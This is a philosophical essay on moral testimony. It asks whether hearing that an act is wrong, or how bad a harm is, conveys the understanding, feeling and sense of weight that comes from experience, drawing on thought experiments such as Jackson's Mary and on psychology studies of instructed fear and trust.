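A person grasps a general principle, such as that lying is wrong, only if she is disposed to have fitting emotions about the cases she becomes aware of. She should be angry to discover that her husband has been hiding an affair, but delighted to discover that his trip to the shops was a surprise outing to the opera. She need not have had these emotions yet. Most people grasp that child sacrifice is wrong without having witnessed or vividly imagined it, because they are disposed to feel horror if they do.

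The paper also argues, against Hills, that her six abilities are signs of understanding and not what understanding is. A person can understand something without having it in mind. Eleanor's friend, here called Mary, understands why eating meat is wrong even when she is asleep. She also has all six abilities then, so having them can't be what it is to have that understanding actively in mind. Nor does it seem that the abilities are a dormant state of understanding, which becomes active only when Mary uses one of them. Her understanding also seems active when she sits quietly and reflects on the wrongness of eating meat, without explaining anything or drawing any conclusion. The emotional theory avoids the difficulty, because Mary is still disposed to feel shock and anger at a factory farm when she is asleep.

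Hills could reply by drawing on her comparison of understanding to know-how. A swimmer sitting by a pool and thinking about her stroke knows how to swim but isn't exercising that knowledge, and nobody concludes from this that knowing how to swim isn't an ability. Hills could likewise say that when Mary quietly reflects, she is thinking about something she understands, and could use that understanding if she needed to.

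### Does feeling too little show a failure to grasp?

The paper's most striking example is the Holocaust. Nearly everyone knows it was atrocious, but many people would say nobody can really comprehend how atrocious. On the emotional theory, this is because no human being can feel as much horror and grief as would be fitting. Hills's account seems to give the wrong result, since it isn't hard to explain what made the Holocaust atrocious or to recognise that other genocides were too.

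The example is powerful, but it conflates understanding why the Holocaust was atrocious with grasping how atrocious it was. People find it easy to understand why, but the full weight of the atrocity seems beyond them. The abilities Hills describes are not meant to measure that weight, so she could accept the example without changing her account of understanding why.

The difficulty may also have more to do with size than with emotion. Nobody can picture millions of people or the volume of the sun. The football and the apple seed help people grasp the sun's size without making them feel anything about it. Perhaps people can't take in the Holocaust because they can't imagine so many separate lives and deaths, and they would feel more if they could. In that case, their weak feelings would be a result of the failure to grasp it, not the failure itself.

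A historian might spend thirty years working on records of the camps. She wept over the first files, and now she can read them all day and then cook dinner. She also knows far more now and is quicker to see what a bare entry in a transport list meant for the family it names. If her understanding depends on the strength of her emotions, or even on her disposition to have them, she understood the Holocaust better in her first week. It is more natural to say that she understands it better now but feels it less. A defender of the emotional theory could reply that she has lost something, and the historian might agree. But she might say that she had lost a feeling she thought she ought to have, not that she had forgotten how terrible the events were.

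A smaller case supports the same point. Suppose Helen takes a sedative before she talks to the police about Martin, and it halves her distress for the afternoon. She can still say that the fraud was worse than the burglary, and she would still give up a great deal to stop the same fraud from happening to Joan, so it would be strange to say that the sedative had halved her grasp of what he did.

A victim of a racist injustice who is only slightly frustrated does seem to be missing something, but we would need to know more about her to say what. If she thinks the injustice is no more serious than a late train, and would do no more to prevent it, she hasn't grasped it. But she may judge its seriousness correctly, fight it for years and simply not be an emotional person, in which case she lacks only the feeling. Dishaw's account can explain the first case without mentioning emotion. He argues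 that moral understanding also concerns how a fact supports an action, and she may not see what the injustice gives people reason to do.

In most people, feeling and grasp go together closely enough that weak feeling is a warning sign of weak grasp. On the emotional theory, grasp consists in having the fitting feeling. This is a stronger claim, and the examples of the historian and the sedative are reasons to doubt it.

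### Google Morals

Robert Howell imagines Google Morals, an app that gives only moral verdicts and is never wrong. A person wondering whether to order a steak types in the question and follows the answer. He never acts wrongly by following the app, but Howell worries about his character. A kind person has true beliefs about when to help, but she also notices when someone is in trouble, feels for him and wants to do something about it, and each of these supports the others. The app gives its user the true belief without the awareness, feeling or desire that accompany it in a kind person.

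Acting on someone else's moral verdict can still be admirable on a particular occasion. Wodak imagines a spy in a villain's laboratory who finds a note from a reliable informant, telling him that there is a big red button in the next room, that it will be hard to push and that morally he must push it. He pushes it and saves the day. The spy seems to deserve some praise, and more than if the note had mentioned only a button that was hard to push. Wodak accepts that acting on someone's word may fall short of an ideal, but he doesn't find that puzzling, because most things fall short of an ideal.

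Howell can agree about the spy, who had only one note and no time. His worry is more serious for someone who uses the app every day and never tries to work out what its answers have in common. It would remain even if the app could produce the right feelings. Suppose it sent a short film with each verdict, and the film always moved the user to the right degree. The user would then resemble Brandon, a museum visitor Nguyen invented for a different purpose. Brandon always follows an audio tour. He looks at every detail it mentions and accepts its judgement of a painting only when he can see for himself that the painting has the qualities it describes. But he never looks at anything else, and he never forms an opinion without the tour. He experiences each painting first-hand, but something important is still missing from his life with art. Similarly, the app user would feel the right thing about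 each case he asked about, but he might fail to notice a wrong he hadn't thought to look up.

### What a story can add

Fletcher's thesis is about verdicts given without reasons. People who want others to feel something usually say more than that, as Helen did in her letter to Joan.

A detailed account removes much of the difficulty of passing on a feeling. It gives the reader something definite to react to, and if the writer tells it well, the reaction will seem deserved. The reader also doesn't have to produce the feeling at will, because it can come as she attends to what happened. Hutton's Wilma was horrified by slavery in this way, although she had only read about it in a novel.

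Vivid detail can affect people even when they already accept the verdict. Boston University's *Grasping*, a description of one philosopher's research, gives the example of Americans who watched footage of the Vietnam War. Many of them already believed that war was horrific, but the footage brought them closer to grasping its horrors. The philosopher holds that a person grasps something when she experiences it and thinks about it at the same time. A reader has to imagine the scene that footage would show her, and she also has to supply the emotions. Helen's letter can make Joan indignant because Joan is already disposed to be indignant about people who exploit their friends.

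Martha Nussbaum has long argued that novels improve people's moral perception by making them attend to particular characters and care what happens to them. Olivia Bailey gives empathy a similar role. By imagining a situation from another person's point of view, we can come to see her emotion as making sense. If Joan does this when Helen says she felt sick for weeks, she will see why losing the money was only part of what upset Helen, and she won't think Helen is exaggerating.

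Gregory Currie is sceptical about how much people learn from fiction. Readers often feel that a novel has taught them something about human beings, but they would feel the same if the novelist were good at making false psychology convincing, and Currie thinks the evidence of real learning is thin. His doubts matter less for the events Helen reports in her letter, because Joan can check them. They do apply to the feeling the letter produces, because a story can move people whether or not it is true, as when Helen handed over £9,000 after Martin told her a story about his daughter.

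## Can someone who has never suffered a harm know how bad it is?

Helen told Joan that Martin's fraud was worse than the burglary. Suppose nobody has ever burgled Joan and no friend has ever cheated her. The letter may make her indignant, and she may be able to explain exactly why Martin acted wrongly. But if Joan said she knew how bad the fraud was, Helen might well answer that Joan had no idea.

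Helen could mean that Joan underestimates how bad the fraud was, or only that Joan doesn't know what it felt like. People easily confuse the two, because someone who suffers a harm usually learns how serious it is and how it feels at the same time. Much of the philosophical work on the question starts with physical pain, a simpler harm than betrayal.

### Mary burns her hand

Bertrand Russell drew the distinction between knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description in 1911. A woman with a dull headache is directly aware of it. She doesn't infer it from anything, and her awareness is more than a collection of true beliefs. Russell thought this awareness counts as knowledge because it puts her in touch with the world. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq mentions another argument, based on ordinary language. People say they know that the sun is shining, but they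 also say they know the pain of losing someone, as if one could know the pain itself and not just truths about it.

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, from 1982, is the best-known attempt to show that description leaves something out. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns something, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, he changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism.

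Joan's question depends on the earlier part of the story, in which a person who knows a great deal about an experience still learns something by having it. It doesn't depend on whether physicalism is true. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch retells the story with pain. Mary now knows the whole physiology of pain, but her room is so safe that nothing has ever hurt her. (A few people are born unable to feel pain.) One day she burns her hand.

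Jackson gave Mary only scientific information, which makes her a poor test of what people can learn from one another's accounts. A better test would also give her the diaries of burns patients, some good novels and a trustworthy teacher who has told her that burns are terrible. She still seems to learn something when she is burned, and the question is whether any of it is moral knowledge.

### Kahane's argument

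Kahane (2009) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that a person who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, or knowledge of what is good or bad or of what people have reason to do. As Mørch describes Kahane's view, the person learns what pain is like, why it is bad, and why we should not inflict it on others.

Kahane aims his argument at internalism about practical reasons. Internalists hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire or other motive that she has, or that she could reach from her present motives by thinking clearly. A reconstruction of the argument has three steps:

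1. A person who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge.
2. Internalism cannot explain how she gains it.
3. So internalism is not an adequate theory of practical reasons.

Internalists can say that the burn gives Mary a reason to run her hand under the cold tap, because it gives her a strong desire for the pain to stop. But acquiring a new reason isn't the same as making a discovery. It probably seems to Mary that she has found out something about burns that was true before she had one, and that is true of other people's burns whatever she wants. An internalist could answer that she has discovered a fact about herself, that she would always have wanted to avoid this if she had known what it was like. This answer is plausible for her own burns but less plausible for a stranger's, because Mary could learn how much a burn hurts and still have no desire that a stranger's burn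 would frustrate.

Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, also opposes the theory that pain is bad only because people dislike it, and not because of how it feels. Supporters of this theory point out that some people don't mind pain, and that such pain doesn't seem bad in itself. He thinks one can accept both points and still hold that ordinary pain is bad because of how it feels.

Even if Kahane is right about all this, his argument needs a further premise to count against moral testimony, because his conclusion is about what reasons depend on. To show that words can't convey the badness of pain, one must add that nobody could have told Mary beforehand what she learned from the burn. That doesn't follow from her having learned it by experience, since a traveller who learns on arrival that a town has two bridges could have read it in a guidebook.

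### Could her teacher have told her?

Mary's teacher did tell her that burns are terrible. If he is reliable and she has good reason to trust him, then on the view that McGrath and the optimists share, she knew this before she burned her hand.

Many philosophers think that Mary gains new knowledge of an old fact by coming to know it in a new way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives an example of how this can happen. John is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and he has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam, perhaps because he has read it somewhere, without realising that he is there himself. When he finally thinks "I am in Amsterdam", many philosophers would say that he has learned no new fact. But he will act differently, for instance by no longer looking for St Mark's Square. In the same way, Mary may have known for years that burns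 are bad, and now that she knows that *this* is bad, she may respond very differently to the same fact.

There is reason to think Mary couldn't have known even the old fact. In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee imagines someone with a purely functional concept of pain, who thinks of it only in terms of what it does, perhaps as the state that injuries cause and that makes people pull their hands away. Lee thinks she could not work out from this concept that pain is bad, because to do that she would need to grasp how pain feels. He credits Kahane with a longer argument that people can't know pain is bad until they know what it feels like.

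The claim that Mary can't know that pain is bad seems too strong if it includes knowing it on someone's word. Before her release, the original Mary could learn from friends that the sky looks blue to most people. She couldn't picture it, but it would be odd to say that she didn't know it. Similarly, Mary can use the word "pain" for whatever her teacher uses it for, and believe him when he says that it is bad. Lee himself says only that a person in her position can't learn how bad pain is from how it feels, which leaves open that she could learn it in another way.

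Anyone who has spent her life in one room, as Mary has, has probably been bored, and perhaps lonely. She knows from her own case what it is for an experience to be bad, and has to learn only that burns are bad too, and much worse than boredom. This is one reply to the objection that her belief is hollow because she can't know what "bad" means when people say it of an experience. The objection would be harder to answer if it were made about a being that had never had a bad experience of any kind.

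### New abilities

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow think that Mary learns no fact. On their view, knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, above all the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. Lewis adds the ability to predict one's own behaviour. In his example, someone who knows what Vegemite tastes like can easily predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

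This theory implies that words can convey every fact about pain, which is encouraging for testimony. But an ability can matter more than a fact. After the burn, Mary can imagine another one and tell at once that she would give up a week's holiday to avoid it. Before it, she could have read that most people would do the same, but she couldn't have found this out by imagining a burn. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, someone who only reads about a harm lacks this ability, just as someone who only reads about swimming can't swim.

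The theory has trouble explaining how Mary can reason from what she has learned. Brian Loar pointed out that a person can think "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". Mary can think that if burns feel like this, she was wrong to tell her brother to stop making a fuss about his. People draw conclusions from things they take to be true, and an ability is neither true nor false. So Mary seems to gain something more like a belief, though she may gain abilities as well.

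The theory may be more plausible for the badness of pain than for pain itself. Mørch suggests that a physicalist could treat normative knowledge of pain as an ability to express an attitude or to prescribe what people should do. When Mary holds up her hand and says "this is bad", she would then be expressing horror at the burn rather than reporting a new fact about it. Non-cognitivists already think something like this about moral judgements in general, so they would have no special difficulty with Mary.

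### Why people avoid pain

Mørch's own claim is that feeling pain explains why people avoid it. Before the accident, Mary knew that people try to avoid burns and knew about the nerves involved. Every explanation she could give rested on further laws, and eventually on the basic laws of physics, which nobody can explain. After the accident, she can say that people avoid burns because burns feel like this. Mørch thinks that no further question remains, because anyone who asks why a feeling like this makes people avoid it can find the answer by attending to the pain again.

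Mørch adds a second character, Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people try to avoid it. Mørch thinks that if Maya stepped on a sharp nail, she could immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some reason not to. People normally discover regularities by observing many cases, but Maya would need only one. We can easily imagine billiard balls passing through each other, whatever we know about them, but it is hard to imagine that terrible pain would make people want more of it simply because of how it feels.

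Perhaps evolution built into us the expectation that pain makes people avoid it, and we mistake this for insight. Infants seem to expect that objects won't affect one another at a distance, and they probably didn't work that out. Mørch replies that adults can still conceive of action at a distance if they try, and don't feel that they understand why it would be impossible. Another objection is that some patients report pain they have no urge to avoid. Mørch therefore limits her claim to pain that has its usual unpleasantness. This brings her explanation closer to being trivial, since calling a feeling unpleasant may just mean that people want it to stop. She replies that Mary can pick out the unpleasantness by how it feels, without describing its effects. That seems right, but her whole case then depends on whether readers can imagine pain that attracts people.

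Mørch says she is explaining why people do avoid pain, not why they should, but her account helps to show what testimony leaves out. Maya's teacher could have told her that everyone tries to avoid pain, and she would have known it. He could also have told her, correctly, that people avoid it because of how it feels, but she couldn't have got much from this explanation until she stepped on the nail. Eleanor's friend can write down the whole reason why eating meat is wrong. Someone explaining why people avoid burns has to say "because it feels like this", and a reader who has never been in pain won't know what "this" is.

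The same gap may affect part of moral understanding. Mary could always have said that burning people is wrong because it makes them suffer. She would have passed Hills's test, since she could apply this reason to scalds and electric shocks and notice that it doesn't apply to sunbathing. But she understood the word "suffer" only by description.

### How bad is it?

Being burned seems to give Mary a new way of knowing that burns are bad, and perhaps a better understanding of why. Joan, however, wants to know *how* bad a harm is.

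Lee makes the strongest case that people can learn how bad a harm is from experiencing it. He defends metaethical experientialism, the thesis that facts about what an experience is like explain facts about whether it is good or bad. On his view, anyone who knows what extreme pain is like can know from that alone that it is bad. This contradicts the widely held principle that nobody can derive an ethical conclusion from purely descriptive premises.

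In support, Lee asks us to imagine a "hedonic invert", whose pains hurt as much as ours but who concludes from them that pain is good. Philosophers have argued that a perfectly rational person could have monstrous moral views, such as that killing for fun is permissible. But as far as Lee knows, nobody has argued that a perfectly rational person could be a hedonic invert. Lee thinks this is because the invert has what he needs to know that pain is bad but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Lee also asks what you would think if you learned that a demon had been deceiving you all your life. You might conclude that there had never been any tomatoes, but not that nothing bad had happened when you were in pain.

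Lee also argues that someone who knows what an experience is like can usually tell roughly how good or bad it is. His examples include drinking coffee, swimming in a pool and petting a friendly wombat. It is hard to think of an experience that someone remembers clearly with no idea how good or bad it was. If Lee is right, Helen knows roughly how bad her weeks of feeling sick were, and Joan doesn't know it in the same way.

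This supports only part of what Helen might say to Joan, because Lee is talking only about experiences. He thinks the gap between description and ethics may well remain for other questions, such as what people are obliged to do. A burn from a torturer can feel the same as a burn from a stove, and a virus could have made Helen feel just as sick, so these feelings can't show that anyone acted wrongly.

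Some harms also involve no feeling for a person to be acquainted with. A doctor who gossips about a patient wrongs her even if she never finds out, and many people would say that he also harms her. Helen's case is partly like this, because Martin was exploiting her trust before she suspected anything. That is presumably one reason she thinks the fraud was worse than the burglary. She learned of the exploitation by finding the other lenders, and Joan can learn of it by reading what Helen found. The nausea that followed may have shown Helen how much the friendship had mattered to her, but it didn't make the deception any worse.

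Lee also describes one way to know how bad an experience is, but his argument doesn't imply that it is the only way. A person can also learn a lot about how serious a harm is from comparisons. Suppose a man who has had a broken wrist and a kidney stone tells Joan that he would rather break his wrist three times than have another stone. If Joan once broke her wrist, she now has a fair idea of how bad kidney stones are. The comparison is rough, and another patient might have said twice or five times. But Joan is much better informed than she was, and she could sensibly decide to drink more water because of what he said.

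Even Mary, before her burn, could use comparisons. A former patient might tell her that he would rather spend a month shut in a room like hers than have the dressings on a bad burn changed once more. Mary knows what a month in her room is like. From comparisons like this, she can learn how bad a burn is relative to other bad things and what it would be worth giving up to prevent one, though not how a burn feels.

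The philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined an extreme case of this in 1958. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a Martian who feels no compassion or piety watches people commemorate the armistice. He can predict everything they will say and do, but he can't share or imagine what they feel. From his predictions, he can tell how much any of them would sacrifice to prevent another war, and his ranking of human harms might be more accurate than any human's.

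If people's judgement of harms is generally good and the Martian has reason to believe so, it is hard to see why he couldn't know on their authority that one harm is worse than another. Someone could object that he knows only how bad people think a war is, not how bad it is. He does depend on their judgement, since he has no view of his own to compare with theirs. If most people greatly underrated some harm, he would underrate it too, and he couldn't notice the mistake for himself.

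Experience also has weaknesses as a guide to how serious a harm is. Helen knows one fraud very well, but an investigator who has never lost a penny and has interviewed four hundred victims could be a better judge of how much harm such frauds usually do. He learned nearly everything he knows about the subject by listening to other people, and he will have met some who recovered within a month and others who never trusted anyone again. A court deciding how severely to punish fraud in general would do well to ask him as well as Helen.

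### Knowing another person's pain

A person can have all this information and not care. He can agree that a kidney stone is three times as bad as a broken wrist and still be unmoved by a neighbour groaning in pain. Philosophers have long wanted to show that such a person is making a mistake, not just behaving in a way the rest of us dislike.

Atiq thinks the indifferent man's mistake is a kind of ignorance. The man may know many truths about his neighbour's suffering, but he isn't acquainted with it. Atiq means acquaintance with the neighbour's own pain, not with a similar one. Suppose a woman could feel another person's very headache, together with that person's felt aversion to it. Atiq argues that nothing in the feel of a headache marks it as belonging to one person rather than another, so she would experience both the pain and the aversion as her own. She would therefore want the other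 person's headache to stop. She could escape it by cutting the connection, but then she would lose her knowledge of the headache. If she wanted to keep that knowledge and her aversion outweighed her other desires, she would have to relieve the headache.

Something like this may happen in real life. Atiq discusses Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains share a band of tissue. In one film, Krista reports that her sister has a headache, and both girls then howl at the same moment. The rest of us have to rely on empathy. Atiq thinks our distress at another person's suffering approximates acquaintance with that suffering. Responding by helping takes a form of intellectual courage, because looking away would often be easier.

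The theory describes looking away well, since looking away does resemble a refusal to know something. It explains less well why some people care and others don't. Nobody apart from the twins has the knowledge Atiq describes, so a devoted nurse lacks it just as a torturer does, and the difference between them must come from empathy and courage. But after years on a burns ward, a nurse may feel as little as the historian of the camps does among her files, and still work hard to relieve her patients' pain because she believes it matters.

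Atiq's standard is also too high to separate Joan from a reader who has been through a similar fraud, because that reader is acquainted only with her own suffering, not with Helen's. She can use her memory of it to imagine Helen's, as long as she knows that it is the right memory to use.

Testimony can help with that. In an example by Martine Nida-Rümelin, Marianna has grown up without colours and then sees some for the first time on abstract paintings and painted furniture. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which one matches the way the sky looks to other people. She has had the right experience but doesn't know that it is the right one. A friend could point to the blue slide. Helen could do the same for Joan by writing that it was like the week after Joan's father died, when Joan kept remembering things she wanted to ask him. If Helen has chosen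 well, Joan now has some idea of how Helen felt. Joan has learned which of her own feelings to think of, rather than getting a new feeling from the words, so this works only if she has had one that is close enough.

### Relying on people who have suffered the wrong

Choosing a comparison is much harder for social harms such as racist or sexist humiliation. A man who hears about an insult will probably imagine how he would feel if someone said the same words to him. If he has never been treated with such contempt, he may decide that he would laugh it off.

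Laurence Thomas argues in *Moral Deference* (1992) that this kind of imagining is not a safe guide, even for people of goodwill. A member of a group that society treats as inferior lives with the possibility of such insults, and this shapes how she experiences each one. Thomas thinks that outsiders owe her moral deference, which means starting from a presumption in favour of her account and not discounting it because it differs from what they imagine they would feel.

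Thomas's term is misleading because he means something different from the "pure, direct deference" that Fletcher discusses. He wants the outsider to listen to an account of what happened and what it was like, and to listen well enough to win the speaker's confidence. He isn't asking anyone to accept a verdict without reasons. In the best case, the listener can then bear witness, which means speaking to others about the speaker's pain, on her behalf, with knowledge and conviction.

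Uma Narayan reached a similar view in *Working Together Across Difference* (1988), an essay on cooperation between people who suffer a form of oppression and people who don't. She holds that the oppressed know their oppression more immediately and subtly than outsiders do, and that their emotions contribute to this knowledge. An outsider may understand that a racist remark makes its target angry but miss the humiliation mixed with the anger, and may not recognise the same contempt when it takes a less obvious form.

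Narayan allows that outsiders can understand, since otherwise it would make little sense to criticise them for failing to. She also thinks the oppressed can be wrong, especially about the causes of their situation. She recommends what she calls methodological humility, which means that outsiders should assume they may be missing something when an insider seems to be mistaken.

The personnel officer who thought the manager's jokes were harmless could use this advice. Suppose the jokes were about the accent of the junior colleague, Nadia. The officer has heard two of them, and neither seemed unkind. Nadia tells her that the manager has made one nearly every day since January. Nadia now rehearses each sentence before a meeting, and she has stopped speaking unless someone asks her a question. She says the jokes have been worse than missing a promotion last year, and she would take a pay cut to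 move to another team.

Thomas's and Narayan's advice makes sense only if testimony conveys a good deal, but not all, of what the person who suffered the wrong knows. If it conveyed nothing important, there would be no point in the officer's relying on Nadia. The officer would also have no need to rely on her after their conversation if testimony conveyed everything, since the officer could then judge the jokes as well as Nadia does.

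From Nadia, the officer can learn the verdict that the jokes were wrong. In this case she also learns the grounds, including some she could never have observed in the two jokes she heard. She learns much of the weight too, which is probably the most valuable part, because she had thought the jokes were at worst a little tactless and so misjudged how much they mattered. Nadia's comparison with the promotion corrects this, and the officer can rely on it without being able to feel what lies behind it.

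Nadia mostly can't convey to the officer how the harm feels. The officer may remember feeling awkward in a foreign country, and Nadia can tell her whether that is at all similar. But if the officer could always return to a place where nobody remarked on how she spoke, her memory will leave out what Nadia minds most. Nadia can only partly pass on the ability to recognize the harm. The officer can look out for other jokes about accents, but like Jones's Peter, she may need someone to point out the next remark that differs slightly from those jokes.

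Thomas and Narayan are less helpful when the people who have suffered a wrong disagree about it. Suppose that Nadia's colleague Elena has the same accent and hears the same jokes, but says that they are nothing. A presumption in favour of those who have experienced the jokes applies to both women, so it doesn't help the officer decide how much weight to give each woman's word. The officer could ask whether the manager jokes about Elena as often, and whether Elena has less to lose. She should also remember that people can get used to bad treatment, and that someone who depends on her manager for a reference has a reason to call his jokes harmless. Nadia might have a reason to exaggerate too, if she hopes for a transfer.

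The officer will have to make up her own mind, and she can do so without having felt what Nadia felt. She can conclude that the jokes harmed Nadia more than the lost promotion did, and treat the manager's conduct accordingly, with very little idea of what it is like to rehearse every sentence before a meeting.

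## Do people learn as much about harm and trust from being told as from experience?

Mary, Barney and the Martian are fictional, but psychologists have put real people in roughly similar positions, with much milder harms such as a small electric shock, a partner who keeps a dollar, or an arm in ice water. Hardly any of these experiments were designed to test moral testimony, and each is relevant to only one or two of the six things that Helen may have gained from Martin's betrayal.

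### Danger

In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told participants that they might get a shock when one stimulus appeared and would be safe when another appeared. Only this instruction linked the first stimulus to a shock, but participants still showed a bodily fear response to it, which the researchers measured through the effect of sweating on how well skin conducts electricity. The left amygdala, part of a brain region that matters for learned fear, was also more active during the threat, and its activity rose with the sweating.

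The participants presumably all knew what pain was and could use that knowledge to understand the sentence. The experiment doesn't show how the sentence would affect someone who had never been hurt.

Andreas Olsson and Phelps compared this kind of fear with two others in *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces* (2004). One group got mild shocks while looking at an angry face. A second group watched someone else react to shocks paired with the face. A third was only told that the face meant a shock. When the face later appeared in plain view, all three groups reacted about equally strongly.

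The researchers also flashed the face for a few hundredths of a second and covered it at once with another picture, so that people would not notice it. The groups that had been shocked or had watched still reacted, but the group that had only been told did not. Phelps later said that fear learned by observation looked more like conditioning than instructed fear did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*.

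This is probably the clearest sign in any of these experiments that being told about a threat doesn't teach everything that experiencing it does. A person who has only heard about a threat seems to need to notice it before she can react. If trust works in a similar way, Helen might feel uneasy when a borrower looks embarrassed, before she has worked out why, while Joan would have to notice his expression and remember the letter. But the experiment used shocks, not betrayals, and all three groups saw the same face again. The result is therefore evidence about motivation, the urge to get away from a known threat, but not much evidence about recognition, which would mean reacting to a new face that nobody had labelled.

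The result with hidden faces also depends on people not having seen them, which is hard to establish. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, a later study, supports part of the result. In it, 30 people saw pictures of snakes or wallabies, one of which signalled something unpleasant. They sweated more at that picture whether or not another picture masked it, and wallabies worked as well as snakes. But the study didn't compare experience with instruction, so it doesn't confirm that instructed fear fails when the picture is masked.

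Another experiment makes the contrast between watching and being told look less sharp. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, 35 men each watched a male friend get shocks. All the observers reacted strongly when their friend did. Later, though, only those who could say which stimulus was dangerous and which was safe reacted more to the dangerous one. So their lasting fear went along with knowledge they could put into words. How people watch also matters. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, observers who had deliberately increased their empathy with the person they were watching learned the most fear.

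### Does experience add anything for someone who already knows?

Joan will meet Martin after reading about him, much as someone might hear about a shock and then get one, or not. In *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) told 32 people that shocks would follow two patterns on a screen, but gave shocks after only one. They explained the missing shocks in a way that gave people no reason to doubt what they had heard about the other pattern. Any difference between people's reactions to the two patterns must come from the shocks themselves.

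Mertens, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *Fear expression and return of fear following threat instruction*, extended this work and measured how strongly people startled as well as how much they sweated. Real shocks could increase fear beyond what the instructions had produced. But the instructions caused fear at once, and later information that the situation was safe didn't completely remove it. After the fear had faded, it came back to the same extent whether or not people had ever received a shock with the stimulus.

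People learn much of this simple kind of fear from words, then, and experience adds to it. The two may also affect the brain differently. Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, studied people while the link between stimulus and shock changed. What people had been told altered learning from the shocks in two brain regions, but not in the amygdala. This would help explain why someone can know that a danger has passed and still flinch.

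People who learn from shocks in experiments rarely learn from the shocks alone. In *Human fear conditioning depends on stimulus contingency instructions*, a preregistered study of 102 people, Mertens, Boddez and colleagues (2020) varied how much they told participants beforehand about which stimulus came with the shock. They found that conditioning depended on these instructions. If they are right, some of the apparent effect of experience in earlier studies may have come from what the experimenter told participants.

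### Trust

Economists study trust with a game in which one player can give money to another and hope to get some back. Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, added descriptions of the other player to the game. Delgado and Dilmore (2008), in *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*, describe what happened more fully.

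Each participant read about three fictional partners. The good partner did voluntary work and had recently saved a woman from a fire in a club. The bad partner had tried to sell tiles from the space shuttle Columbia on internet auction sites. The neutral partner had missed a flight that crashed, a dramatic event unrelated to his character.

The participant then played 24 rounds with each partner. In every round she had a dollar to keep or share. If she shared it, it tripled, and the partner either split the money with her or kept it all. The researchers had fixed the partners' behaviour so that each of them, including the rescuer and the man with the tiles, shared half the time. An even split would give her $1.50, so sharing was worth 75 cents on average, less than the dollar she could have kept.

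Before the game, participants rated the good partner as more trustworthy than the bad one. Afterward, the ratings no longer differed, so participants had apparently learned from experience that the three men behaved alike. But they shared more often with the good partner throughout the game, even in the last rounds.

Delgado and colleagues think this happened because what people had read made them rely less on feedback. In brain scans, activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning by trial and error, depended on whether the neutral partner had just shared or kept the money. The difference was weak for the bad partner and absent for the good one. Atlas and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which instructions about rewards also changed how nearby regions responded during learning.

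Some of this persistence would have been reasonable. Suppose a player starts out 90 per cent sure that the good partner shares 70 per cent of the time, and thinks that otherwise he shares half the time. He then shares in 12 rounds out of 24. That result is about eight times as likely if he shares half the time, but she should still be about 53 per cent confident that he shares 70 per cent of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because by the end the players said that the partners were equally trustworthy, yet they had still been favouring one of them.

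So the description blocked learning, or at least kept it from affecting what people did. That fits Jones's view that trust is a way of seeing someone and not just a belief about him. It also shows that a few paragraphs can create such an outlook, which gives Helen some reason to hope that Joan will not only believe her letter but also see Martin differently. But Joan already likes Martin, while the players had no history with their partners.

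The game is a poor test of whether descriptions help, because the researchers made them irrelevant. If the rescuer had been more honest than the man with the tiles, a player who relied on the descriptions would have known whom to trust in the first round, and one who ignored them would have lost money finding out. The experiment does show how slowly people drop a misleading description, which matters for motivation. It also matters for recognition, because a reader who has heard that someone is good may be worse at noticing that he isn't.

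Elsa Fouragnan and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of learning more directly in *Reputational Priors Magnify Striatal Responses to Violations of Trust*. Twenty people played repeated trust games, sometimes with information about a partner's reputation and sometimes without. Again, players kept relying on the information even when experience cast doubt on it. But when a cooperative partner let them down, the caudate responded more strongly if they had heard good things about him. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a description makes the brain ignore feedback. Perhaps the players noticed the betrayal but excused it.

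### Moral belief

*The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions* (Rottman, Young and Kelemen, 2017) comes closest to the philosophers' question. The researchers showed 120 seven-year-olds from the Boston area 12 pictures of aliens doing strange but apparently harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. The children said whether each action was "wrong" or "OK".

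The children were in four groups of 30. After each picture, one group heard that the action was really disgusting and gross, and another heard that it was really angering and irritating. The third group heard neither description, but the researchers had sprayed a bin in the room with a commercial fart spray and had the children sniff a box of it to find out what the planet smelled like. The fourth group only saw the pictures.

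Children who heard that an action was disgusting had 2.9 times the fourth group's odds of calling it wrong, and those who heard that it was angering had 3.1 times the odds. With the smell, the odds were 1.9 times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant. Rottman and Kelemen had found in 2012 that children condemned such actions more when they heard the word "disgusting" in a smelly room, but they couldn't tell whether the word or the smell was responsible. The new study suggests that the word was mostly responsible.

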